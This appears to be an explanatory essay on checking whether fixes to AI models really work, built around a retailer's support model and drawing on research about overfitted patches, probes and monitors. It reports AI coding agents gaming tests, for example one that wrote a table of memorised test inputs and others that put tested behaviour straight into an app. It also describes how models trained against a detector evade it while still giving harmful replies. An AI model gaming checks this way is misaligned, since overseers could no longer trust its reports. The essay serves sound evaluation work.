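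Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested many kinds of saliency map on bugs they had planted. For one bug, they put every bird in the training data on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. They confirmed the flaw without using a map, by showing that the trained model could tell empty pictures of sky from empty pictures of bamboo 97% of the time. The maps correctly highlighted the background.

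The maps did worse on other bugs. When the researchers mislabelled 10% of the training examples, the map for a mislabelled picture looked much like the map from a model trained with the right label (similarity of 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical). One family of methods produced maps that didn't depend on the weights in the network's upper layers, so those maps can't show whether a repair to those layers worked.

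The maps also gave people little help. Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 participants to act as quality testers and decide whether to recommend a dog-breed classifier for sale. The participants mostly judged by the classifier's predictions. For the model that relied on backgrounds, most said the map hadn't highlighted what they expected, yet some still recommended the model.

Newer tests are not much more encouraging. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) repeated part of the study with a trained algorithm in place of the participants. Given saliency maps, the algorithm detected mislabelled training data with only 50–65% accuracy, while the classifier's prediction alone was enough to detect the bug. The researchers in the sky-and-bamboo test also knew which cue to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022)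 concerns the harder case, in which the cue is unknown. An engineer checking a repair is often in that position, because the retrained model may have picked up a different cue.

Maps are still useful for suggesting what might be wrong. If a model uses the sky to recognise birds, it should call a bird in a bamboo forest a dog, and anyone can test that without a map before and after the repair.

### Patches that pass the tests that shaped them

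The second step is to check the repair on cases that were not used in making it. The best evidence for this comes from automated program repair, where researchers have long used "overfitting patch" to mean a fix that passes the available tests but is still wrong. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) traces the term and cites an estimate that such patches inflated reported success rates by an average of 6.2 percentage points on SWE-bench, a popular set of real bug reports on which AI systems compete.

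*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) reports the 449-task experiment mentioned earlier, in which revising patches against generated tests made passing those tests weaker evidence that a patch was correct. The revised patches did much worse than the overall figures suggest. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, revision got 22 more patches through the generated tests, but 14 of those failed the hidden tests. When the model could no longer see the generated tests and was told only whether it had passed, revision got 14 more patches through, and 8 of those failed the hidden tests. The retailer's engineers faced the same risk, since they also saw little more than a score after each round.

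More recent agents build whole systems, and their failures are bigger too. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests of each feature, and withheld tests that combined those features. Every model did nearly perfectly on the visible tests. The worst gaps between visible and hidden results grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Instead of a working compiler, one agent wrote a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. This suggests testing the retailer's model on combinations of conditions that the fine-tuning data covered separately, such as a Spanish-speaking customer who quotes a shop assistant about a warranty.

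A second kind of measurement can reveal a flaw that more tests of the same kind would miss. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to write a reusable library, and tested it through a demonstration app. In 7 of the 12 runs where agents could use the tests while working, at least one major part of the library was missing or unused, because the agents had put the tested behaviour straight into the app. Those seven runs scored 221 or 222 out of 222. Ma and colleagues confirmed the problem by disabling the library's code, and in one run all 29 column-resizing tests still passed.

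Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) describe the same pattern in security research. In *P2Patch*, they call it the oracle-reuse problem, where the same evidence is used to guide a patch and then to judge it. In 41% of their runs, an AI agent found a different way to exploit the same weakness after a patch had blocked the original attack. Their system adds each new attack to the list that the patch must block, and tests the final patch on attacks that the agents never saw.

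### When the independent test is wrong

Fresh tests also have error rates. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened the official SWE-bench tests and ran them on 11,041 patches that had passed the originals. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%, and the leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The faulty patches had passed because the original tests were too weak. The patches hadn't been tuned to those tests, which are hidden from the competing systems. One original test tried only text passwords, so it passed 25 patches that failed on numeric ones.

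Tests can also be too strict. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) flags 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and 35% in the harder SWE-bench Pro, as having tests that require more than the task description does. After a language model relaxed the tests on flagged tasks, 61% of the patches that had failed only those tests then passed. Some of these patches may still be wrong, because relaxing a test can also let bad patches through. A retailer's reviewer would be too strict in the same way if they failed every reply that didn't contain the words "30 days".

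Having an AI model write the fresh cases takes little effort, but the cases can miss many faults. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), most agents' tests were valid 88–96% of the time but caught only 38–56% of planted faults. It seems to help if the model has not seen the builder's conversation. In Sion and April's experiment, an AI verifier kept from that conversation caught more of the 46 planted faults than the builder's own tests did. Using a model from a different company brought no further improvement.

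Even good hidden tests don't settle what counts as fixed. In *ROBODX* (Dan, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 repaired simulated robots with two planted faults each. Of 50 repairs, 49 passed every hidden check, but only 17 removed both faults. None of the remaining faults caused a failure in the hidden scenarios on its own. One was a missing speed limit, which does no harm while the steering works but makes things much worse if the steering is faulty. Many of the others were settings whose correct values the documentation never gave, so the model can hardly be blamed for missing them. If the flaw was described as "the robot leaves its route", the 49 repairs fixed it, but if it was described as "the controller fails to slow down in turns", the repair that left out the speed limit did not.

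### A check that contained the answer

A check can reveal the answer even if the repair never used it. In *A Verifier Can Leak the Answer*, Zhu and Chang (2026) describe finding this problem in their own work. They had planted faults in a simulated inventory-management decision agent (not a language model) to see which of two algorithms located them better. Each test produced a list of suspect components, and the algorithm had to pick the set of components with the lowest total weight that included at least one from every list.

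The two algorithms gave the same answer in all 12 cases, and in 9 of them it was the planted fault. When Zhu and Chang audited the tests, they found that some of the rules for producing lists concerned exactly one component, and that one kind of test altered exactly that component. This produced lists whose only suspect was the planted component, and such lists identified the planted components in all 9 cases audited. With the most obvious rule removed, the faults were still recovered in 8 of the 9. In every case, the forced choices left nothing else to decide, so both algorithms were correct without having to solve anything.

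The retailer could easily repeat this mistake when it tests its checks on planted flaws. If the engineers use the same sentence templates to plant false beliefs about return periods and to write the test prompts, the check will find every planted flaw but may find few natural ones. Zhu and Chang suggest swapping the target. The engineers would plant a flaw about warranties, run the check built for return periods, and see whether it still reports a flaw about return periods. If it does, the result comes from how they set up the test.

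### The worst category improves by itself

When people choose what to repair by looking at the worst results, a test on fresh cases can make a useless repair look effective. Suppose the support model fails on 5% of prompts in each of 20 categories, and the engineers try 100 prompts in each. They should expect 5 failures per category, but the counts will vary by chance, and the highest of the 20 will be about 9 on average. If the worst category is warranties, the engineers might make a change that does nothing, try 100 fresh warranty prompts, and find about 5 failures. The failure rate would seem to have nearly halved. If the first count was 9, the second will be lower about 94% of the time.

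This is regression to the mean. Results picked for being extreme are partly extreme by luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to a new measurement. In practice the categories differ in their true rates, so part of the worst category's excess is usually real, but the first measurement can't show how much.

Something similar happens with individual conversations, because language models often give different replies to the same prompt. Suppose the support model wrongly agrees 30% of the time on some prompt. If the prompt is among the 1,200 because the model happened to agree that day, asking again will produce a sound reply 70% of the time without any repair.

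The remedy is to run the unrepaired model on the fresh prompts too. If both models fail on 5 in 100, the test shows no benefit from the repair, whatever the original report showed. This doubles the reviewers' work, but comparing the old model on the original prompts with the new model on fresh ones mixes the effect of the repair with the effect of having chosen the worst category.

### What zero failures can show

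Suppose the repaired model goes through $n$ fresh cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of that is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. So 100 cases without a failure support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 3%, and 300 support a limit of 1%. For small $n$, the rule slightly overstates the limit. Zhu and Chang saw no false alarms among 20 components and report an exact upper limit of 13.9%, where the rule gives 15%. They add that their result supports only this upper limit and does not show that the true rate is zero.

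A limit of 1% may be less comforting than it sounds, because it allows up to 200 wrong confirmations a month if 20,000 customers state something false each month. The limit is also an average across categories. To put the same limit on each of 20 categories, the engineers would need 300 clean cases in each, or 6,000 in all.

The rule assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the conversations that matter. Three hundred prompts made by changing the product name in ten templates are closer to ten independent cases than to 300. It also assumes that the check detects every failure. If reviewers notice only 80% of bad replies, the limit rises from 1% to 1.25%.

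### How a held-out set wears out

A held-out set is most reliable the first time anyone uses it. Suppose engineers test 20 candidate repairs on the same 100 held-out prompts, and each repair has a true failure rate of 5% but fails on different prompts. The lowest failure rate they measure will be about 1.4% on average. If they choose that repair and report its score, the difference from 5% is due to luck, even though no one trained on the held-out prompts.

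Dwork and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, studied what happens when analysts use earlier results to decide what to try next. In one demonstration the data were pure noise, so no classifier could do better than chance on new cases. An analyst who repeatedly consulted the same held-out data when choosing variables still ended up with a classifier that seemed to do much better. Their solution is an algorithm that limits what the analyst learns about the held-out data. It returns the training result when the training and held-out results roughly agree, and otherwise returns the held-out result with random noise added, so each answer reveals less.

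A retailer can get much of the benefit with a simpler rule, which is to limit the number of attempts and reveal only pass or fail. Suppose a pass means no failures in $n$ cases, and the engineers stop at the first pass or after $k$ attempts. Each "fail" sends them on to one next candidate, so at most $k$ candidates could ever face the test. The chance that one with failure rate $p$ gets through is at most $k(1-p)^n$, and the limit becomes

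$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{\ln(k/0.05)}{n}$$

With 300 cases, allowing ten attempts instead of one raises the limit modestly, from 1% to 1.8%. The formula holds only if the engineers learn nothing from a failed attempt except that it failed. Once they read the failed conversations and write fine-tuning data about them, it no longer applies, and those cases belong with the original 1,200.

Held-out tests can leak information even when nobody means to read them. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) describes a held-out test suite for AI coding agents in which rerunning the tests on a wrong program could produce error messages containing the exact text that the tests expected. The retailer would do better to have someone outside the repair team run the held-out conversations and withhold the replies, and to draw a new batch whenever the engineers need to see what went wrong. New conversations arrive every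 day, so this mainly takes reviewers' time.

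## When the detector is also the training signal

The retailer's engineers checked the probe's score after each round of fine-tuning to decide whether to continue, but they did not train the model on the score. A more cautious team would have run the probe only once, on the finished model, and a more ambitious one might have trained the model directly to lower the score. Passing the probe would mean something different in each of these cases.

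| What the detector did | Example at the retailer | What a pass is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Only found the flaw | The engineers write fine-tuning data from complaint records and run the probe once, at the end | What the probe's miss rate implies |
| Chose among candidate repairs | They fine-tune ten models without looking at the probe and keep one that passes | Nearly as much, if the candidates are really different |
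| Supplied the score that training lowers | Fine-tuning minimises the probe's score | Possibly nothing |

What the engineers actually did lies between choosing and optimising, because each round started from the previous model and its score.

### Discarding failures or training them away

In 2025, AI safety researchers argued over an example that shows how much the difference can matter. Suppose developers have a long list of ideas for training an aligned AI, one that does what they intend, and 10% of the ideas work. They also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. Out of 100 models, each trained on a different idea, 10 are aligned, and 9 of those pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and 9 of those pass too. If the developers discard each model that fails and keep trying until one passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned. They will need five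 or six attempts on average.

Now suppose the test is easy to get around. For every misaligned model that fails, a slight change to the weights gives a model that is just as misaligned but passes. The developers add a penalty for failing the test to the training loss. Training moves the weights in small steps, so it will probably reach the nearby passing model before it reaches an aligned one. If this happens every time, all 100 models pass but only 10 are aligned, so a model that passes has a 10% chance of being aligned, the same as without the test.

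The second result assumes that training never mends a model that the test catches. Let $g$ be the share of the 81 caught models that it does mend. If every model passes in the end,

$$P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{10 + 81g}{100}$$

This reaches 50% when $g$ is about 0.49. Training against the test therefore beats discarding failures only if it fixes at least about half of the flawed models that the test catches. It also takes one training run instead of five or six, which matters if each run is expensive.

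A published reply to the example made the same point in terms of odds. The odds that a passing model is aligned are the odds before the test, multiplied by how many times more likely an aligned model is to pass than a misaligned one. Training against the test tends to shrink the multiplier, but it can also improve the starting odds, so its overall effect depends on the product of the two. The starting odds might improve if the penalty applies early in training, when the model is still too weak to get around the test, and if the good behaviour it learns at that stage persists. The reply also suggested that a good test is better used on trial models that take little compute, to find and drop bad ideas before the main run.

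The example treats the candidate ideas as independent, but they come from the same people and rely on the same data and methods. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes at the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. That chance falls to 10% if one model fails before another passes, and to about 1% if two fail first. Anyone who reports a pass should therefore report how many candidates failed before it. If the retailer makes ten models from much the same fine-tuning data and only the tenth passes, it probably passed by luck.

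Discarding models that fail a weak test also helps little. If 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, discarding the failures raises the chance that a remaining model is aligned to only about 2%. Developers also rarely pick their next idea at random. They build on whatever scored well before, which moves them partway from selecting among models towards optimising for the score.

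### An adversary at chance level

An early experiment shows how misleading it is to measure $g$ with the detector used in training. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained networks to classify tweets without encoding the author's race, gender or age. The tasks included telling positive tweets from negative ones and predicting whether a tweet mentioned another user.

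An encoder turned each tweet into a list of numbers. One classifier used the list for the task, while a second classifier, the adversary, used it to predict the protected attribute. Training adjusted the encoder to help the first and defeat the second:

$$\min_{\text{encoder}} \; L_{\text{task}} - L_{\text{adversary}}$$

Each $L$ measures how wrong a classifier's predictions are. The adversary kept learning throughout, so the encoder always trained against the latest version of it. The two groups were the same size, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

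On the sentiment task the adversary's accuracy at predicting race fell to 49.0%, which is chance level. Elazar and Goldberg then trained a fresh classifier with the same architecture on the same tweets, and it reached 56.0%. On tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%. The adversary was at about 50% in the other settings too, and fresh classifiers beat it every time:

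| Task and attribute | Fresh classifier, no adversarial training | Fresh classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The training removed some of the information, but very little for gender, even though the adversary's own score suggested complete success. A fresh classifier could still detect the attribute in the training tweets, which suggests that the encoder had not simply memorised how to hide it there. Using five adversaries at once lowered the sentiment figure to 54.8%, but using two raised it to 57.4%, and no variant removed the information completely.

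Elazar and Goldberg mention other work from the same year that reported only the adversary's accuracy. They advised against trusting that number and recommended training a separate classifier afterwards, preferably on unseen data. This takes little compute, and in their experiments even a classifier of the same design as the adversary was enough to expose the problem.

### Frozen and updated probes

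*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) returns to the question with language models, and compares probes that stay fixed with probes that keep learning. The researchers started with two small chat models that complied with harmful requests, one based on Mistral 7B and one on Llama 3 8B. They fitted probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless replies. Then, for up to 50 steps, the model wrote replies, the probe scored the activations, and fine-tuning lowered the score. With a single linear probe, the loss was

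$$\max(0,\ 1 + z) + \beta D$$

averaged over the tokens of the replies. Here $z = w \cdot h + b$ is the probe's score, which is positive when the probe registers harm, so the first term is zero once the score is −1 or lower. $D$ measures how far the model has drifted from the original on ordinary prompts, and $\beta$ sets how much that counts. Nothing in the loss depends on whether a reply would actually help someone do harm.

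A frozen probe kept its original weights throughout, while an updated probe was trained a little further after every step, using the current model's activations on the same labelled examples.

The researchers measured behaviour separately. Another language model rated each reply from 0 to 1 for how much real help it gave with the harmful request. They used 100 prompts to pick the best step of each run, among those that kept at least 95% of the model's general ability, and then tested that version on 40 other prompts. They also fitted a fresh linear probe to each selected model. These are the results for training against a single linear probe:

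| Model | Harmfulness of replies | Fresh probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Mistral, frozen probe | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Mistral, updated probe | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| Llama, before | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Llama, frozen probe | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Llama, updated probe | 0.22 | 0.90 |

With frozen probes, the probe's part of the loss fell to zero, but harmfulness on the 100 prompts stayed above 0.40 for every model and type of probe. Training had changed the activations enough to eliminate that loss without changing most of the behaviour. An engineer who saw only the loss would have reported a complete repair. Training with updated probes did repair most or all of the behaviour, and a set of 16 updated non-linear probes reduced harmfulness to 0.01 on Mistral and 0.05 on Llama. In terms of the earlier example, $g$ was low with frozen probes and much higher with updated ones.

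The last column gives the AUROC of a fresh probe, which can't show whether a repair worked because it is about the same for the original model, the failed repair and the successful one. The researchers measured it on replies from a labelled dataset, which the model read but didn't write. A high value means someone can still build a working detector for this model. To learn whether the model still writes harmful replies, they would have to run that detector on the model's own output.

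This also explains why similar detector readings counted as failure in 2018 and success in 2026. Elazar and Goldberg wanted to remove the information, so a fresh classifier that could recover it counted against the repair. The 2026 researchers wanted harm to remain detectable, because a chat model may need to recognise harm to avoid it.

The behavioural score also misses some failures, because a reply can be harmless and still be bad. The models trained with updated probes explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. More often they answered a different, harmless question, such as treating a request for dangerous instructions as a cooking question, or produced broken text, especially on Mistral. The retailer's model could likewise satisfy a probe by writing nonsense whenever a customer got the returns policy wrong.

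The repair was also fragile. After further fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless conversations, the Llama model trained against 16 updated probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while a conventionally safety-trained Llama stayed at about 0.12. A retailer that later fine-tunes its model for an unrelated reason would have to repeat the verification.

The researchers ran a similar experiment on honesty with the reasoning model Qwen3-14B. They measured how often its answers under pressure were consistent with the beliefs it had stated without pressure. This rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single updated probe and to 0.70 with the set of 16, and the replies remained coherent. But they used the same 100 prompts to pick the best step and to calculate the reported score, so part of the gain may come from picking a step that scored high by chance.

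### Probes on a frozen copy

Another way to keep training from simply changing the activations that a probe reads is to run the probe on a different model. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this in *Features as Rewards* to reduce hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) in Google's Gemma 3 12B.

They used probes mainly to save money. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its better outputs, needs millions of judgements. They estimated that having Gemini 2.5 Pro check claims by web search for the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000, compared with about $3,800 for probes.

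One probe identifies the factual claims in Gemma's answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma has to maintain, correct or retract it. Two other probes then grade the corrections and retractions, and their grades supply most of the reward. These grading probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the new text. The model in training can raise its reward only by writing different text, because changes to its own activations don't affect the copy.

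The model could still learn to write text that misleads the probes. Prasad and colleagues found that learning the intended behaviour was easier in this case than evading the probes, but they say more optimisation might change that. The quality of the detector also seems to matter. An earlier version of the project used Gemma's own written judgements as the reward, and the trained model hallucinated more, which they attribute to Gemma being a poor judge.

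Their main result is a 58% fall in hallucinations, which has three parts:

- The trained model made fewer false claims to begin with, which accounts for 10 percentage points. On average they fell from 17.5 to 15.8 per answer.
- Inserting corrections and retractions into an answer made the rest of it more accurate, which accounts for 35 points.
- The corrections and retractions dealt with some of the false claims directly, which accounts for 13 points.

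The 58% fall therefore applies to the model running with its probes, and someone who downloaded only the trained model would get the 10% fall. Training also doesn't account for all of the 58%, because the untrained Gemma, with the same probes and inserted corrections, already showed a fall of about 31%.

Training also had a side effect. The monitoring probe sometimes flagged true claims. The untrained model stood by these claims 37% of the time, but the trained model almost never did, because maintaining a claim earned no reward. The 58% figure already accounts for these mistakes, which occurred about once per answer, but they are still a new flaw, and one the retailer would recognise. A support model trained this way might stop confirming false statements and start withdrawing true ones whenever anyone questioned them.

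### Whether the probes still worked

The monitoring probes, which the reward never targeted, caught 62% of false claims before training and 61% afterwards. (Their AUROC was 0.94 in development, when Gemini had already marked out the claims. In use they also had to find the claims and work at a fixed threshold.)

The grading probes are the harder case, since training did optimise their scores. Prasad and colleagues had the trained model write 32 responses to each flagged claim and used the probes to help select one. The selected responses corrected about 23% of the false claims and properly retracted about 32%, whether the probes read the frozen copy or the trained model itself. Goodfire, the company where the researchers work, takes this similarity as a sign that the activations are more stable than people might fear, according to its own account of the work, *Features as Rewards*.

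That is good evidence that training had not scrambled the activations, but it isn't evidence that the probes were as informative as before. Text that misleads a probe on the frozen copy might also mislead it on the trained model. A rough check is to compare how much each model gained in the same results from selecting among 32 responses instead of taking one. The share of false claims handled properly rose from 17% to 31% for the untrained model, but only from 52% to 55% for the trained model. Training may already have fixed most of what the probes could detect, or the trained model's 32 responses may just have been more alike. Selection did raise the share of claims the trained model corrected, from about 17% to 23%, so the probes were probably still somewhat informative.

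### One grader for the training data and the result

All these percentages depend on which claims are judged false. In Prasad and colleagues' work, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search labelled the roughly five million claims from which the researchers drew the probes' training data, and it graded the corrections and retractions. It then scored the final result with the same prompts and settings. The 999 test questions were new, but their labels came from the same source as the training labels.

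Suppose, for example, that the original model makes 20 false claims per answer, but the grader counts only 16 because the other 4 are of a kind it can't check, such as misdescribed court cases. Probes trained on the grader's labels learn to miss the same kind, so training doesn't target it. If training halves the number of false claims the grader catches, the grader's count falls by 50%, from 16 to 8, while the true number falls by 40%, from 20 to 12. If the model also learns to make 4 more false claims of the kind the grader misses, the grader's count still falls by 50%, but the true number falls by only 20%, from 20 to 16.

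Nothing in the results shows that this happened. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that they reused the grading system, and say that this makes most labels consistent "by construction". They also checked more than 500 random examples by hand, repeating the web searches themselves, which makes a gross error in the labels less likely. But they did these checks throughout the project to assess the grading system, and they report no error rate, so the checks can't be used to correct the 58%. When they asked Gemini which model's answers it preferred overall, it chose the trained model's 50.9% of the time. That result is reassuring about style, but it comes from the same grader.

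A fairly small check would be more independent. People who know the subjects could take a few hundred claims from the old and new models' answers, without knowing which model wrote which, and look them up in sources they choose themselves. If they found a similar fall in the share of false claims, it would matter much less that the same grader was used for both training and evaluation.

### A higher reward without more success

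Optimising an internal score can fail even when the model's weights never change. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* describes a simulated experiment with Octo, a model that controls robots. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many separate features, and found features that tracked the task and its stages. In a small pilot, the features were also associated with success.

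The robot then scored several possible sequences of movements on those features and carried out the highest-scoring one. This involved no training. The chosen movements scored much higher than random ones, but the robot succeeded in only one of four trials, the same as when it chose at random. Without this selection step, Octo succeeded in all four.

Four trials are far too few to estimate a success rate, but the experiment shows that a feature that helps describe what a model is doing can be useless for improving it. It also qualifies the favourable view of choosing among candidates. Discarding models that fail a test preserves the test's value when the test separates good candidates from bad ones. Always taking the highest-scoring candidate also requires the score to be meaningful at its extremes, where the original data may contain very few cases.

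### The case for holding a detector back

People disagree about whether anyone should train on a model's internals at all. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, has called training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* presents its results as evidence against a blanket ban. It takes the same position as Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who thinks researchers should run more experiments on the benefits and risks.

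The argument for banning, or nearly banning, training on a model's activations is that it may leave developers with no independent way to check whether a flaw is fixed. A developer who trains only on the model's answers can still examine its written reasoning and its activations. If training has used those too, a hidden flaw may look the same as a fixed one. Supporters of this view also distrust developers' incentives, because developers tend to adopt a useful method unless someone has shown that it hides flaws, so a lack of research makes adoption more likely.

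Supporters of training on internals reply that all training optimises some imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and that only experiments can show whether activations are a worse stand-in than answers. They also point out that "internals" covers many tools, so training that defeats a linear probe might not defeat a non-linear one or a probe for a related concept. Some goals may be easier to specify using internals, such as behaving well for the right reasons and not just because the model has recognised a test. And it isn't yet clear that interpretability is reliable enough to be the final test that opponents want to reserve it for.

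Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, argues for using interpretability in training without "fighting gradient descent", the procedure that adjusts the weights. The frozen copy is meant to avoid this conflict, because training can't adjust the activations that the probes read. Goodfire calls its result only a first data point on whether probes stay useful for evaluation. The company sells tools for designing models this way, so it has a financial interest in the answer.

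Updated probes are controversial even among people who favour the research. One worry is that a probe that keeps adapting will push the model until no probe can read the property, whereas after training against a frozen probe, someone can probably fit a new one. The 2026 experiment supports the claim about frozen probes, since fresh probes worked well on the models that had satisfied frozen ones. It gives only slight support to the worry about updated probes. Fresh probes also worked after training with updated ones, though some of the later layers became harder to read when the researchers replaced the probe from scratch at every step. Those runs lasted at most 50 steps on small models, and a longer run could turn out differently.

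The more a repair matters, the stronger the case seems for keeping a detector out of training, but that doesn't require a ban on training against detectors. The critics need a detector that wasn't used in training to catch hidden flaws, and the supporters need one to show that their method works. The retailer could reasonably fine-tune against an updated probe if it no longer counts that probe as evidence and keeps another kind of check that the engineers can't access.

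### Training against one detector and testing the others

How far a held-back detector stays reliable is something that engineers can measure. They train against one detector and see how much the others degrade. The retailer could use its models with planted flaws:

1. Measure the miss rate of every detector on the flawed copies before any repair. The detectors might include the original probe, a non-linear probe, a probe for a related behaviour such as flattery, and the reviewers' test conversations.
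2. Fine-tune the copies against the original probe only, lightly in some cases and heavily in others. Fine-tune another group for just as long without the probe, since probes can also fail when nothing has trained against them.
3. Run the other detectors on the copies in which the flaw survived, and compare their miss rates with the earlier ones and with the group that never met the probe.

Suppose the non-linear probe missed 10% of flawed copies at the start. If it still misses about 10% of the survivors, it is a good candidate to hold back. With the earlier 40% chance of a failed repair, a pass would then leave a 6.3% chance that the repair failed. That chance rises to 25% if the probe now misses 50% of the survivors, and to 37.5% if it misses 90%. In the last case, training against the other detector would have left the probe hardly better than no check, even though nobody trained against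 the probe itself.

The 2026 probe experiment partly addressed this question. After the models were trained against 16 updated non-linear probes, a fresh linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.85 on Mistral and from 0.89 to 0.87 on Llama. These losses are small, but they were measured on ready-made replies, so they don't directly show miss rates on failed repairs. The models trained against frozen probes would be good candidates for measuring those rates, because they satisfied their probes and still gave harmful replies.

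The retailer should use the results only to decide which detector to hold back. If the engineers keep adjusting the fine-tuning until the other detectors also give good readings, they will turn those detectors into training signals too.

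## Checking that the instrument still works on the repaired model

A probe can stop working after a repair even if nobody trained the model against it. Fine-tuning changes the model's activations, but the probe's weights were fitted to the old ones. If the probe flags nothing after the repair, the flaw may be gone, or the probe may no longer be able to detect it.

### The same ranking at the wrong threshold

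A probe flags a response when its score reaches a threshold, which engineers often choose by counting false alarms. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses. At that threshold, it caught 95–99% of deceptive responses.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on a threshold, so adding the same number to every score leaves it unchanged. Fine-tuning can shift the scores in roughly this way. If it adds the same vector $d$ to every activation, every score moves by $w \cdot d$.

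Suppose the retailer's probe gives sound replies scores that follow a bell curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and flawed replies the same curve centred on 3. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of sound replies. The repair then moves all the scores by the same amount:

| Scores after the repair | AUROC | Sound replies flagged | Flawed replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.98 | 1% | 75% |
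| All higher by 1 | 0.98 | 9% | 95% |
| All lower by 1 | 0.98 | 0.04% | 37% |

A downward shift in the probe's scores is the dangerous one for verification, because its only visible sign is that the probe flags fewer replies, which would also happen after a successful repair. If the scores fell by 3, the probe would flag just 1% of flawed replies.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured such shifts across 16 public model updates, for example from a raw language model to its chat version. They trained probes to flag harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and applied the same probe and threshold to the updated model. They also tested two of the updates on a second dataset, for a total of 18 comparisons.

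In the worst case, an update of Mistral 7B, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although the probe's AUROC fell by only 0.0058. No other comparison showed a larger AUROC change in either direction. False alarms at least doubled in 10 of the 18 comparisons, and in all ten the probe also caught more harmful prompts than before, so it had become oversensitive.

A different Mistral update had the opposite effect. The share of harmful prompts caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, and false alarms fell to about a twentieth of their old rate. Anyone watching AUROC would have missed this change, because it only fell from 0.978 to 0.973. These results are very close to the bottom row of the table. They come from only one comparison, so we can't tell much from them about how common the effect is.

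Repairs may cause bigger shifts than general updates do. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned a Mistral model, a safety dataset moved the false-alarm rate 5.5 to 5.8 times as far from its target (on a logarithmic scale) as a general dataset did. The error was largest after only 25 training steps, so even a short repair may cause a large error. However, they did only one training run per dataset.

Counting how many stored harmless prompts reach the threshold before and after an update detects most of these failures. Across the 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer that Shire and Kim examined, this count caught 93.6% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, while a rule based on AUROC caught only 1.9%. The count also correctly cleared 88.6% of the remaining combinations.

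### Re-setting the threshold

Engineers reset the threshold by running stored sound cases through the new model and choosing the score that 1% of them reach. This brought the average false-alarm rate to within 2% of its target in the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tried it.

The re-set doesn't necessarily restore the detection rate, because the calculation uses no flawed cases. For the worst-affected update, the probe had caught 39.6% of harmful prompts on one dataset and 71.3% on another, but after the re-set it caught 35.1% and 62.6%. In the other seven comparisons, it did about as well as before, or better.

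Much larger losses are possible. If the retailer's repair moved the flawed replies' curve from 3 to 1 and left the sound replies' curve unchanged, the false-alarm rate would stay at 1%, but the probe would catch only 9% of flawed replies. AUROC is still worth calculating because it would fall to 0.76.

The sound cases also have to resemble the ones the probe will score. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) reports that thresholds set on a curated collection of harmless prompts produced too many false alarms on real users' prompts in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. The retailer should therefore use its own customers' conversations. It needs plenty of them because a 1% threshold depends on the highest-scoring 1% of sound replies, which is ten replies out of 1,000 but only one out of the hundred or so in the held-out data.

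Even if the repair seems to have worked, reviewers have to read recent live replies before using them as sound examples to set the threshold. A threshold set to flag 1% of those replies will flag 1% of them however many are flawed. Shire and Kim tested a related method, which keeps the threshold at the same rank among unlabelled prompts. When the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5%, the probes caught only 21–32% of them, compared with 37–71% before the update.

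### When the ranking fails too

Duan (2026) found much larger falls in AUROC in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*. The study tested frozen probes in 2,520 combinations of model, topic, layer, update and training sample. After fine-tuning, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43–54% of cases, depending on the method, and ended below 0.70 in about 14%. Quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, caused a fall of at least 0.05 in only 1–3% of cases.

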